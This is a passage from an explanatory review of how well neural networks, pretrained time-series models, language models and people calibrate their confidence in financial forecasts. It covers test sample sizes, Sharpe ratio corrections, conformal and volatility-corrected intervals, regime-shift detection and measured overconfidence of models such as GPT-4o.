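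In stock trading, the most confident forecasts get the largest positions. A model that is calibrated on nine tenths of its forecasts but overconfident on the rest may therefore have a small average calibration error even though most of the money is in the overconfident tenth. A simple way to detect this is to average the error with each forecast weighted by the size of the position it would produce.

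Splitting the forecasts into groups leaves less data in each. Testing 20 groups at the 5% level also produces one false alarm on average, even for a perfectly calibrated model, so the analyst should choose the groups in advance.

### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose a model states 55% but is right only 52% of the time, the error that turned the Kelly bettor's typical gain into a loss. The number of independent forecasts needed to detect it is roughly

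$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the stated probability and $p_1$ the true one. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the error. With 0.55 and 0.52, $n$ is about 2,200.

A model that makes one forecast a day for the whole market would need almost nine years of forecasts to reveal a small calibration error that could still lose money. A model that makes 500 stock forecasts a month appears to need less than five months, but if those 500 provide only as much information as 19 independent forecasts, it needs about nine and a half years. In that time a regime shift is likely, and the developers will probably have changed the model. About ten independent forecasts are enough for the classifier that states 90%, so a short test can rule out extreme overconfidence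 but provides little evidence about smaller errors.

Proving that a model has any advantage is harder still. Showing that a hit rate of 52% is better than 50% takes about 4,900 independent forecasts, and showing that the honest classifier's Brier score is better than a coin toss's takes nearly 20,000. Forecasts of the full distribution make better use of the data for some purposes, because the size of every return gives information about volatility, whereas a count of rises and falls uses only each return's sign. An analyst can detect a badly understated volatility within a few years, even when the quality of the directional forecasts remains unclear.

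### From calibration to decisions

The most direct way to test whether confidence estimates improve decisions is to run the same strategy twice on the same point forecasts, once with the estimates and once without. Both versions need the same average market exposure. Otherwise, if the version with the estimates simply holds less stock, the estimates will appear to have reduced the risk.

Two further useful comparisons are to replace the network's confidence estimates with each stock's past volatility, which takes very little computation, and to shuffle the network's estimates among the stocks in each month. If the strategy does equally well with shuffled estimates, any benefit came from changing the overall size or spread of the positions, not from identifying which forecasts to trust.

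Trading costs can shrink or reverse the gain from using confidence estimates. Suppose the estimates add 0.10% a month before costs but require extra monthly trades worth 40% of the portfolio, at a cost of 0.20% of the amount traded. The extra trades then cost 0.08% of the portfolio, which leaves a gain of 0.02%. Statistical noise also makes such small gains hard to detect. If the monthly difference in returns with and without the estimates has a standard deviation of 1%, even the 0.10% gain before costs would be only about 1.5 standard errors from zero after 20 years.

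Zhao and colleagues recommend that studies report the forecast horizon, when the data became available, the controls against leakage, the results in different market regimes, and the costs and constraints of acting on the forecasts. These details would help readers judge whether a reported gain could be achieved in practice.

### Sharpe ratios after machine learning

Researchers often summarise such a backtest with a Sharpe ratio, which is an uncertain estimate. For independent, roughly normal returns, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.22 after 20 years. The example stock's ratio of 0.43 would therefore have a 95% interval from about zero to 0.87. Selecting the best of several strategies also inflates the ratio. If a researcher tries 20 independent strategies with no value, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4 on average.

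When a neural network supplies the signal, the usual standard error of the Sharpe ratio treats the network's forecasts as fixed and allows only for the randomness of returns in the test period. That is reasonable for judging one trained network. But researchers often want to know how valuable the underlying information is, meaning the Sharpe ratio the same portfolio rule would have if it used the true expected returns. The usual interval doesn't account for error in the forecasts when used to estimate that ratio. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* addresses this problem.

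The paper's correction uses the network's own forecast errors in the test period. In the simplest case, the investor holds a position equal to the forecast $\hat\mu$, when the true expected return is $\mu$. The usual estimate of the strategy's mean return averages $\hat\mu r$ over the realised returns $r$, and its expected value is $\hat\mu\mu$ instead of the desired $\mu^2$. The correction adds $\hat\mu(r-\hat\mu)$, and the expected value becomes

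$$\hat\mu\mu + \hat\mu(\mu-\hat\mu) = \mu^2 - (\hat\mu-\mu)^2$$

After the correction, the error in the estimate depends on the square of the forecast error, so it is much smaller when the forecast is reasonably good. If the true return is 1% and the forecast is 0.8%, the usual estimate is 20% too low and the corrected one is only 4% too low. For other portfolios, the correction also accounts for how much each position changes when the forecasts change. The paper replaces the sharp cut-offs of a decile portfolio with smooth ones so that these position changes are well defined. It also applies a similar correction to the variance.

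One simulation study trained a network on pooled data from 50 to 500 stocks and tested a true hypothesis at the 5% level, with 1,000 simulations per setting. For a market-timing strategy, the usual test wrongly rejected the hypothesis 7–11% of the time with 50 stocks and 34–54% with 500. Adding stocks averaged out the noise in the index's returns but not the network's error about the signal that all stocks shared, so the usual confidence interval narrowed around the wrong value. The corrected test rejected the hypothesis 4.5–7.4% of the time. For long-short portfolios, the usual test rejected it 12–20% of the time and the corrected test 5–11%, with the worst results for 50 stocks.

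On US stocks from 1987 to 2021, the correction mattered most for market timing. All nine forecasting methods had a Sharpe ratio significantly different from zero under the usual test, but only six did under the corrected test. The three that lost significance were all neural networks. For one of them, the estimated ratio barely changed, from 0.492 to 0.487, but its standard error rose from 0.196 to 0.273. Under either test, no timing strategy significantly beat holding the market.

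The evidence for long-short portfolios was stronger. The simplest network had a corrected Sharpe ratio of 2.17, more than ten standard errors above zero, while the two deepest networks had ratios that were not significantly different from zero in either test. These returns exclude trading costs, so the test is stronger evidence that the company characteristics contain useful information than that an investor could have profited from it.

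## How well calibrated neural forecasters are on market data

Neural networks can estimate the odds of ordinary price moves quite accurately while underestimating the odds of large ones. However, the evidence from market prices is limited, and some of the most detailed measurements cover cryptocurrencies over a few seconds rather than stocks over a month.

### Price moves over a few seconds

*UQ-LOB* tested neural networks on order books, the lists of outstanding buy and sell orders, for seven cryptocurrencies on the exchange Kraken. The data contain 5.2 billion events from November 2025 to February 2026, with the first 15 days of February used for testing. Each network forecast the mean and standard deviation of the price move over the next 5, 10 or 15 seconds. It received the current order book and 15 recent stretches of order-book data, each with the price move that followed, so it could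 forecast a larger standard deviation when the market had become more volatile.

The training loss also included a penalty for miscalibration. If errors are normally distributed and the stated standard deviation is right, the average size of an error is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, standard deviations. The penalty sorts the forecasts into $B$ groups by the size of the predicted move and measures how far each group is from that figure:

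$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\operatorname{mean}_{i\in b}\frac{|\mu_i-y_i|}{\sigma_i}-\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\right)^2$$

The test results were:

| | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 68% intervals | 68.2% | 68.2% | 68.1% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Average error per currency at the 68% level | 4.8 points | 4.8 points | 4.5 points |

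The 68% intervals have almost exactly the right coverage on average, but nearly twice the stated 5% of outcomes fall outside the 95% intervals. The penalty allows this because it fixes only the average size of the errors, so many small errors can offset a few very large ones. A fat-tailed distribution (a Student's t with between three and four degrees of freedom) would fit both coverage figures. If the errors followed it, a 99% interval would contain only about 95% of outcomes, so moves outside it would be about five times as common as stated. For a trader using leverage, these extra large moves matter more than anything in the first row.

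The last row shows that errors also cancel between currencies. If errors are normally distributed, a network whose 68% intervals contain 63% of outcomes understates volatility by about 10%. The mean-variance rule would then make positions about 23% too large, which is a modest error for this field.

The networks' confidence was also useful for choosing between forecasts. At the 5-second horizon, the average F1 score for "up" and "down" calls (which combines the share of calls that were right with the share of moves the network caught) rose from 0.42 on all forecasts to 0.57 on the most confident tenth. Part of that rise is automatic, because confident forecasts come disproportionately from periods when the price moves. Among large moves alone, where guessing scores about 0.5, the F1 score for falls rose from 0.69 in the more confident half of forecasts to 0.88 in the most confident 1%.

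The test period was short, but it differed from the training period. Bitcoin's price stayed roughly flat over 5 seconds 70% of the time in the training data and 27% in the test data. The paper doesn't compare its method with ensembles or dropout, so it is hard to tell how much the recent outcomes contributed.

### Stock returns

Monthly stock returns give far fewer chances to check a forecast. The lowest quantile that the network of Baruník and colleagues (first version 2024) forecasts marks a one-in-20,000 event. Checking such forecasts on 1,000 stocks over 20 years would give 240,000 stock-months. If the results for any two stocks in the same month have a correlation of 0.05, these carry about as much information as 4,700 independent stock-months. That is enough to tell a true 5% quantile from one that returns fall below 6% of the time. But a one-in-20,000 event would occur only 0.24 times,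 on average, in 4,700 independent stock-months, so 20 years of data can't show whether the extreme quantiles are right.

In Kaya and Nguyen's stock-selection test, most prediction sets contained a single label, and coverage was close to the stated level. Together, these results suggest that the task was much easier than real forecasting. If a classifier is right 55% of the time on the stocks for which it gives one label, and gives both labels for the rest, it can reach 90% coverage only by giving a single label for at most 22% of stocks. Giving mostly single labels at any high confidence level therefore requires a classifier far more accurate than return forecasters usually are. The task was probably easier because Kaya and Nguyen split the data randomly over time and removed the middling stocks.

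Evidential regression has a mixed record. In *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), it had a better log score than dropout or ensembles on every data set in a general regression benchmark. In finance, *ProbFM* (2026) applied it to cryptocurrency returns and found that its point forecasts were competitive with those of other methods, but this is little evidence of whether the stated uncertainty matched the errors. Wong and colleagues, mentioned earlier, found that it is miscalibrated when volatility clusters. Sanderink cites this finding in one sentence without figures, so it deserves less weight than a result whose size is known. It is plausible, though, because a network can widen its range in a turbulent week only if its inputs reflect the turbulence and it has learned how much to respond, and nothing in the evidential loss models how volatility carries over from one day to the next.

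### The disagreement over pretrained models

Time-series foundation models are networks trained on many kinds of numerical data, which users can then apply to a new series without further training. Most output quantiles or a full distribution, so an investor gets a confidence estimate with no extra work.

Adler and colleagues found these estimates to be fairly good. They tested five such networks against ARIMA and against N-BEATS, a neural network that they trained separately on each data set. Their main measure was the probabilistic calibration error, or PCE, which compares each forecast quantile with the share of outcomes below it:

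$$\text{PCE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{q\in\{0.1,\dots,0.9\}}\bigl|q-\text{share of outcomes below the } q \text{ quantile}\bigr|$$

The pretrained networks had errors close to or below 0.05 on five of the six data sets, and generally did better than the two other methods. Every method did badly on the sixth, which contained monthly patent counts. Unlike many other deep networks, the pretrained networks were not generally overconfident.

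Even a small PCE can correspond to a large error in an investor's positions. If returns are normally distributed, a forecaster who understates volatility by 27% has a PCE of 0.05, and the mean-variance rule would make that forecaster's positions 1.9 times too large. A forecaster who states a volatility of 4% when it is actually 8% has a PCE of only 0.10. PCE also doesn't measure calibration in the tails, because it uses no quantiles below 10% or above 90%.

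*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* argues that the verdict depends on how the analyst averages. It proves that

$$\text{PCE}_{\text{pooled}} \le \text{PCE}_{\text{by horizon}} \le \text{QCE}$$

Adler and colleagues used the first figure, which pools all horizons. The second measures each horizon separately. The quantile-conditioned error (QCE) also separates forecasts by the value of the predicted quantile. Suppose a network puts the 5% quantile at −8% for calm stocks and at −24% for volatile ones, with equal numbers of each. If 2% of the calm stocks' returns and 8% of the volatile stocks' returns fall below their thresholds, the average is 5%, as it should be, but the network is overconfident about the volatile stocks, which can lose the most. The QCE at that level is three percentage points.

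The two papers disagree more about what counts as well calibrated than about the facts. Adler and colleagues report the most lenient of the three measures, and the pretrained networks do well on it. The later paper shows how much that measure can leave out. An investor who sizes positions stock by stock needs the strictest measure.

Recalibration doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the later paper, a standard correction fitted on the earliest 20% of forecasts and applied to the rest reduced the error by horizon for 62% of the combinations of network and data set. The gains were largest where the original calibration was worst. If a network is already roughly calibrated, a correction based on old data can easily do harm.

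Neither paper covers stocks in much depth. Adler and colleagues' six main data sets cover reviews, shopping, glucose, heart rates, crime and patents, but not market prices. The later paper's main figures are averages across many fields. Returns are harder to predict than most of these series, but that alone may not hurt calibration, since a network can correctly estimate how uncertain a noisy series is. Sudden changes in volatility are a more serious worry.

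Pretrained networks have a practical advantage when data are scarce. A 95% conformal interval needs at least 19 held-out errors. A user with 66 months of data who trains a model on 80% of them has only 13 months left for calibration. A pretrained network does not need training on the user's data, so about half of the months can be used for calibration. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025) found in *Foundation models for time series forecasting* that this made conformal intervals more reliable, and that the benefit grew as the data became scarcer. Their data were not share prices, but many financial series are just as short.

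### Coverage in turbulent periods

Zhao and colleagues point out that a forecaster calibrated in one regime may fail after a shift. Average coverage can hide this failure, as it did for the fixed-width interval in the earlier example.

Sanderink found a similar gap between stocks, using market data and a tree-based model. The intervals were meant to contain each stock's ranking error 90% of the time. Standard conformal intervals achieved exactly 90% overall, but their coverage was 22 percentage points lower in the third of forecasts with the highest predicted error than in the third with the lowest. Coverage in the riskier third was therefore at most 78%. Scaling the intervals by each stock's volatility cut the gap to 7.8 points, and scaling them by a second model's prediction of the ranking error cut it to 4.4.

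Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, found the same problem over time. They took 80% intervals from three pretrained networks (Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM) and calculated coverage over every run of 100 consecutive forecasts. On daily bike rentals in Washington, average coverage was close to 80%, but it fell below 60% in some summer periods.

### How adaptive intervals respond

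Adaptive conformal methods change the intervals as new errors arrive. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the confidence level at which it reads the width from past errors. A related method, quantile tracking, adjusts the half-width $q$ directly:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{miss}_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, and $\eta$ is the step size. The interval widens after each miss and narrows slightly after each hit. Over a long period, the miss rate settles near $\alpha$ even if the forecasts are poor.

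The method adapts slowly to jumps in volatility because it widens the interval by the same amount after a narrow miss as after a market crash. If a stock's daily volatility jumps from 1% to 3%, the 95% interval of ±1.96% contains only 49% of returns, and it would have to widen to ±5.9% to contain 95% again. With the step size that Cho and Matteson used, one twentieth of the average past error, each miss adds only 0.038 percentage points to the half-width. Coverage would take about 180 trading days to recover to 80%, and the turbulence might well be over by then. A larger step would speed up the recovery but make the intervals fluctuate more in normal times.

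Cho and Matteson's correction uses the size of the error. They divide each forecast error by the standard deviation the network stated, which gives a standardised error $e_t$, and model its variance with GARCH, a standard method for volatility that dates from 1986:

$$s_t^2 = \omega + a\,e_{t-1}^2 + b\,s_{t-1}^2$$

They then multiply the network's stated standard deviation by $s_t$. If the squared standardised errors average more than one, the network has been overconfident, and $s_t$ widens its intervals. With typical values for daily returns ($\omega=0.02$, $a=0.1$ and $b=0.88$), a single 3% move in the example would widen the interval by about a third, and coverage would return to 80% in about five days. Cho and Matteson prove a general version of this advantage, but only for the first forecast after a very large jump in volatility.

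The main measure is the rolling coverage error, the typical gap between the coverage over 100 forecasts and the intended 80%. The table shows this error in percentage points for forecasts one to four steps ahead, averaged over the three networks.

| Data | Networks' own intervals | Adaptive conformal inference | Quantile tracking | Volatility-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 7.8 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
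| River flow | 10.1 | 19.5 | 18.5 | 6.1 |
| Electricity demand | 8.8 | 15.5 | 12.1 | 5.2 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 8.1 | 15.6 | 9.9 | 6.4 |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster would still have an error of about 4 points, because coverage over 100 independent forecasts varies by chance. The volatility correction therefore removes a larger share of the avoidable error than a direct comparison of the columns suggests.

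The adaptive conformal methods did worse than the networks' own intervals on all four data sets, even though they usually brought average coverage closer to 80%. When the Moirai network forecast river flow, adaptive conformal inference raised average coverage from 74% to 80% but also raised the rolling error from 12 points to 20.

The volatility correction relies on GARCH forecasts, which return to their long-run average as the horizon grows. At 9 to 16 steps ahead, it had almost no effect on the nitrogen dioxide data. Its advantage was also smaller for 95% intervals, which depend more on the shape of the tails.

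None of these four series is financial. The method should suit stock returns, because their volatility clusters strongly and economists have modeled it with GARCH for decades. But it would also face a harder test there, because a pretrained network with a GARCH correction has to beat a plain GARCH model, which any investor can run on a laptop. Cho and Matteson's comparison doesn't include that baseline.

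### Regime shifts that stock-level scores cannot detect

These corrections all deal with changes in the size of the errors, but a regime shift can also make a model's ranking useless while volatility stays the same. Suppose stocks with strong recent price rises have been beating the others by 1% a month, and from January they trail by 1%. The distribution of recent price rises across stocks hasn't changed, so an error predictor that uses them as input will produce the same scores as before, even though the ranking is now harmful.

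Sanderink's theorem, mentioned earlier, covers this example and also sets a limit for shifts in which the inputs do change. It concerns a fixed error predictor and a detector that sees only its scores for all the stocks on a given day. The detector has to decide which of two regimes the market is in, and its balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates in the two regimes, so guessing gets 50%. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the two regimes' joint distributions of inputs, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Then

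$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1+\delta}{2}$$

The proof has two steps. First, by a classical result of Le Cam, the best possible balanced accuracy for telling two distributions apart is half the sum of one and the distance between them. Second, turning inputs into scores can't increase that distance, because the calculation is the same in both regimes.

If $\delta$ is 0.1, no detector can exceed 55%. If only the relation between inputs and returns has changed, $\delta$ is zero and every detector is at 50%, however many stocks it covers. Following the scores over many days doesn't help unless the inputs begin to move differently over time. The same limit applies to alarms based on drifting inputs or on disagreement between fixed models. To detect such a shift reliably, a detector has to use realised outcomes.

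Sanderink presents the theorem as a stock-ranking version of a long-standing distinction in research on data streams, between changes in the inputs and changes in what the inputs predict. If the developer keeps refitting the error predictor on recent errors, the theorem applies only between refits, because each refit brings in realised outcomes.

Sanderink tested both sides of the theorem on photographs, using the average predicted error over large batches as the signal. The results were measured by AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen bad case as worse than a randomly chosen good one. The AUROC was 0.955 when the images were degraded and 0.500, as the theorem requires, when only the correct labels changed.

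### Monitoring realised outcomes

For stocks, Sanderink compared pooled uncertainty with a monitor based mainly on how well the model's recent rankings had worked, and with a rule based on the VIX, an index of the US stock-market volatility implied by option prices. The monitor takes a weighted average of past rank correlations between forecasts and returns, using only forecasts whose 20-day periods have ended. It then makes small deductions for drifting inputs and for disagreement with a second model.

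The results depend heavily on which forecasts are used to classify a day as good. One version uses forecasts whose 20-day window has ended, and the other uses the forecasts the model issues that day.

| Signal | AUROC for completed forecasts | AUROC for forecasts issued that day |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled uncertainty | 0.526 | 0.55 |
| VIX rule | 0.449 | – |
| Past rank correlations only | 0.715 | 0.519 |
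| Full monitor | 0.721 | 0.523 |

The earlier comparison of 55% for pooled uncertainty with 72% for recent accuracy takes one figure from each column. On completed forecasts, the gap is wider, at 0.526 against 0.721. But on the forecasts issued that day, the ones an investor is about to trade on, the monitor is barely better than guessing.

Persistence also explains much of the monitor's AUROC of 0.721. Because consecutive 20-day results overlap, recent results alone can predict the next one fairly well. Sanderink acknowledges this and estimates that the 2,218 days in the sample are equivalent to only about 111 independent ones. The 95% interval for the monitor's AUROC is 0.67 to 0.78, which is clearly above chance, while the VIX rule's interval of 0.38 to 0.51 includes the chance level of 0.5.

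Pooled uncertainty can work when the inputs change. In the first five months of 2024, its AUROC for forecasts issued that day was 0.750, slightly better than the 0.710 for a rescaled version of the monitor. Those months contain only 84 days, or about four non-overlapping forecasts, and an investor could not have known beforehand that this shift would be visible in the inputs.

The VIX is a poor guide to when a model will fail because a model can still work when investors are fearful. In the first half of 2023, the index was on average at the 97th percentile of its past year, yet the model's rankings had a good average correlation of 0.104 with returns. Across eight periods between 2018 and 2024, the monitor's overall assessment was correct in seven and the VIX rule's in five, but eight periods are too few to show that the monitor is better.

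Scoring forecasts before they are complete reduces the delay in detecting drops in accuracy. Sanderink scored each 20-day forecast after five days and raised an alarm when the poor results added up to a set threshold. For sustained drops in ranking accuracy, this early monitor had an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.714 for a monitor that waits the full 20 days. With the same allowance for false alarms, the early monitor caught 10 of the 21 drops that came without an earlier drift in the inputs, and the slower one caught 5. When both caught a drop, the early monitor typically did so 25 trading days sooner.

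The monitor's score also needed calibrating. When read as the probability of a good day, it had a Brier score of 0.266, which was worse than that of a constant forecast of the base rate. A correction fitted only on completed forecasts reduced this to 0.207, which was better than the constant forecast.

These stock figures come from one author's simulations, which end in February 2025. The simulations use the same tree-based ranker as before and the same list of at most 100 AI-related US stocks, which the author chose with hindsight. The AUROC values might be quite different for a neural network or a broader market.

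Sanderink also describes one later episode with live data. In April 2026, after a US tariff announcement, the model's rankings for the first week had a correlation of −0.604 with returns. The monitor's trust score fell from 0.330 at the start of that week to 0.247 a week later, but stayed above 0.20, the level at which the simulated strategy stops trading. A separate alarm for changes in the inputs had gone off on 13 March, almost three weeks before the announcement.

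## Confidence stated by language models and by people

An investor can ask a language model for a forecast and its confidence in it, as one might ask an analyst. A language model is also a neural network, but it states its confidence as text, and it learned to write such text largely from people. The natural baseline is therefore the confidence that people state, which is not very reliable.

### Executives and amateur investors

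The best-known evidence comes from chief financial officers. Each quarter for more than a decade, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey asked hundreds of them to forecast the S&P 500's return over the next year and give an 80% interval for it. Only 36% of the actual returns fell inside the intervals, according to their summary for the research network CEPR. The average interval was 9.4 percentage points wide, while the market's historical volatility implied a range of about 40 points.

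The survey collected more than 13,000 forecasts but contains only about ten independent outcomes, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return and the one-year periods overlap. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, since a calibrated forecaster's intervals would cover four or fewer of ten outcomes only 0.6% of the time. The widths of the intervals also show overconfidence, without any comparison to actual returns.

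If returns are normal and the intervals are centred correctly, 36% coverage means that the executives' intervals implied little more than a third of the true volatility. An investor who used that estimate in the mean-variance rule would take positions about seven and a half times too large. This figure is only a rough guide, because some of the misses must have come from wrong point forecasts.

When the VIX rose, executives also lowered the bottom of their intervals but left the top unchanged.

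Executives who gave narrow intervals for the market also gave narrow ones for their own companies' projects, and their companies invested more and carried more debt. Investment and debt rose, on average, after such an executive joined a company, so fixed differences between companies are less likely to explain the link. But a board that plans to expand may look for a confident finance chief, so the survey can't show that overconfidence caused the borrowing.

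In *Confidence, Overconfidence, and Exposure in Financial Market Decisions*, Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026) asked 402 people in the US to forecast the next week's return on 25 large stocks by choosing one of five ranges for each. Each range had occurred about a fifth of the time over the previous 100 weeks, so random guessing would get about five of the 25 right. Men expected a median of 12 correct forecasts and women a median of 10. Almost all participants (97%) overestimated their score.

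Participants who expected more of their forecasts to be correct also tended to take bolder positions. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.186, so in a random pair of participants, the more confident one was also the bolder one roughly 59% of the time. Overconfidence, measured as expected minus actual successes, correlated more weakly with boldness (0.084). One reason may be that a single week's successes are mostly luck, so subtracting them adds noise.

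The measure of boldness makes the result harder to interpret. After forecasting, participants could choose between $1 per correct forecast and a fixed $5.75. Those who took the fixed sum scored zero for boldness, and everyone else scored at least 25 out of 75. But someone who expects ten correct forecasts should turn down the fixed sum, so part of the correlation may only show that people acted on their beliefs. Filiz and colleagues also measured confidence without manipulating it, so they can't show that it drives exposure.

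The participants then chose between a single stock and portfolios of two, four or six stocks, and were rewarded for a good return relative to its volatility. In this task the link with confidence almost disappeared. The correlation between confidence and poor diversification was 0.151 among women, −0.019 among men and 0.073 overall, and overconfidence was essentially uncorrelated with poor diversification. The data on executives are better evidence that overconfidence and risk-taking go together, although the executives were borrowing for their companies, not picking stocks.

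### GPT-4o's forecasts from past returns

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o nearly the same task as the executives. They drew 50 random months between 1926 and 2023 and ten stocks for each month, one from every size group. For each stock, they gave the model up to ten years of monthly returns, without the company's name or the dates. They asked for the next month's expected return, a lower threshold that the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and an upper threshold that it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. Of the 500 answers, 485 were usable.

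| | GPT-4o | Plain historical figures |
|---|---|---|
| Average expected monthly return | 2.0% | 1.38% |
| Average width of 80% interval | 21.1 points | 24.8 points |
| Coverage of 80% interval | 69.3% | 78.0% |

The right-hand column contains only the average of the past returns and their 10th and 90th percentiles, which can be calculated without a model. GPT-4o had all of these returns in its prompt but still gave worse intervals than those percentiles. Both methods were tested on the same stock-months, so a run of unusual months can't easily explain the gap.

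GPT-4o's coverage is much better than the executives' 36%, but GPT-4o had the advantage of seeing ten years of returns, while the executives answered from memory or whatever information they had. GPT-4o's intervals also widened, as they should, when Chen and colleagues asked for 90% or 98% coverage, whereas people tend to give nearly the same interval whatever level they are asked for.

GPT-4o's expected returns were also too high. It forecast an average return of 2.0%, but the stocks returned 1.12%, although returns are so noisy that this difference alone could be chance (p = 0.11). The difference between the forecast and the historical average of 1.38% is statistically significant. Fewer than 1% of the forecasts were negative.

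The two errors compound when an investor sizes positions. An expected return of 2.0% instead of 1.38% makes a mean-variance position about 1.45 times as large, and an interval 15% narrower makes it about 1.38 times as large. Together they double the position, which would reduce its utility to zero if the historical figures are about right.

Most of the miscalibration was on the upside. Returns fell below GPT-4o's lower threshold 11.4% of the time, close to the intended 10%, but rose above its upper threshold 19.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the skew of individual stock returns, which include occasional very large gains. These gains would benefit an investor who only buys stocks, but they would be losses for the short side of a long-short portfolio and would occur nearly twice as often as stated.

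An earlier version of the paper (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024), based on 10,000 stock-months, found a much smaller shortfall. GPT-4o's intervals covered 76.9% of returns, against 79.0% for the historical percentiles. Chen and colleagues later cut the sample to afford more variations of the prompt. The percentiles did about equally well in both samples, so the later stock-months weren't much harder to forecast. Perhaps the model behind the GPT-4o name had changed. The shortfall remains uncertain, somewhere between two and nine points.

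The optimism appeared in both versions and was hard to remove. Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, apply a suitable model, avoid human biases, or picture the whole distribution before answering. With each prompt, its forecasts stayed 0.56 to 0.87 percentage points above the historical average. Asking it to spread probabilities over ranges of returns, which reduces optimism in people, didn't help either. When they asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, its answer was 4.11%. At that rate, money would grow about 125-fold over the period, compared with about fivefold at the historical average.

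The forecasts also depended on how the data were displayed. When GPT-4o was given the past year's returns as a bar chart, it forecast a monthly return 1.76 percentage points higher than when it was given a line chart of prices for the same year. For the example stock, with 8% volatility and risk aversion of 5, that difference would move the position by 55% of the investor's wealth. An interval around either forecast covers the stock's noise but not this error, which an investor who asks only once would not notice.

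### Confidence in a ranking

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the task from 1,283 past contests in which people had ranked ten stocks by expected return over the next week. The model received 12 weeks of returns for each stock and had to state its confidence in its ranking. The stated confidence averaged 0.73. Adjusting the forecasts for this confidence did not make them more accurate, so the confidence did not help distinguish good rankings from bad ones.

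The meaning of the 0.73 is unclear. Ten stocks can finish in about 3.6 million orders, so the chance that a ranking is exactly right is close to zero. The number might be the chance that the higher-ranked of two stocks does better, but the question didn't specify this, and nobody can check calibration without a defined event. An investor who wants a usable probability has to ask about an event that will clearly either happen or not, such as whether one stock will beat another by Friday.

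The stocks GPT-4o ranked higher went on to do worse, because it mostly put last week's winners on top and, in these data, winning stocks tended to fall back the following week. GPT-4o weighted the latest week's return more than ten times as heavily as the return from the week before, compared with about three times for the human contestants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated in the same way when Chen and colleagues asked them about the whole market.

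GPT-4o was released in 2024 and is several generations old. Its exact coverage is weak evidence of what a current model would achieve on the same task, particularly one that can calculate the percentiles by running code.

### Later models on general questions

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five newer models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market where people bet on real events. All closed after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Nel reports calibration errors from 0.120 to 0.395 and concludes that all five models were overconfident.

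The larger calibration errors are probably exaggerated. Each model was instructed to answer "yes" or "no" and then state the probability of "yes", so a model that is 90% sure of "no" should write 10%. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but stated a probability below 50% only once. It was apparently stating its confidence in whichever answer it had given. The scoring treats a confident and correct "no" of this kind as a confident and wrong "yes". Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest calibration error, seems to have followed the instruction, with 191 "no" answers and 177 probabilities below 50%. The other three models fall in between.

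Nel's results also include a measure that avoids this problem by treating a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". The gap in the fourth column is this measure's average confidence minus accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Published calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points | 0.120 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points | 0.284 |
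| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points | 0.298 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points | 0.395 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points | 0.297 |

The models were still overconfident, but by much less than the published calibration errors suggest. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a calibration error of about 0.06 on 300 questions spread evenly over ten bins. Forecasts made with more than 90% confidence were wrong 15% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. The measured overconfidence of Claude Opus 4.5 is less than two standard errors from zero.

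Nel also argues that extended reasoning worsens calibration. The three models Nel describes as reasoning-enhanced do have the three largest gaps, but the comparison covers only five models, each from a different company, so other differences between them could explain the result.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on trivia, logic, reading and other tasks. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. This nine-point gap depended strongly on difficulty, with the models overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

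The clearest case is a test that Michael and colleagues built from US life tables. Given a person's sex and minimum age, the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is right to within a given number of years. The tables supply the true probability. When the allowed error widened from one year to 20, the models' stated probability rose from 34% to 81%, a smaller increase than in the true probability, which rose from 10% to 92%.

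On this test, the reasoning models did much better than the ordinary chat models. Their average calibration error was 0.037, against 0.150, and their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, against 0.48. But the answers can be calculated from a life table, which the models may have seen in training, and there is no such table for the chance that a particular stock will rise next week.

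People show the same pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones. This is partly statistical, because any noisy judgment of confidence will vary less than actual accuracy does. Forecasting a stock's direction is about as hard as a two-way question can be, so a language model's confidence should be worst calibrated there. The large calibration errors Dehkordi and colleagues found on five-day stock moves fit this expectation. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and measures, and only eight of Nel's 300 questions were about financial markets.

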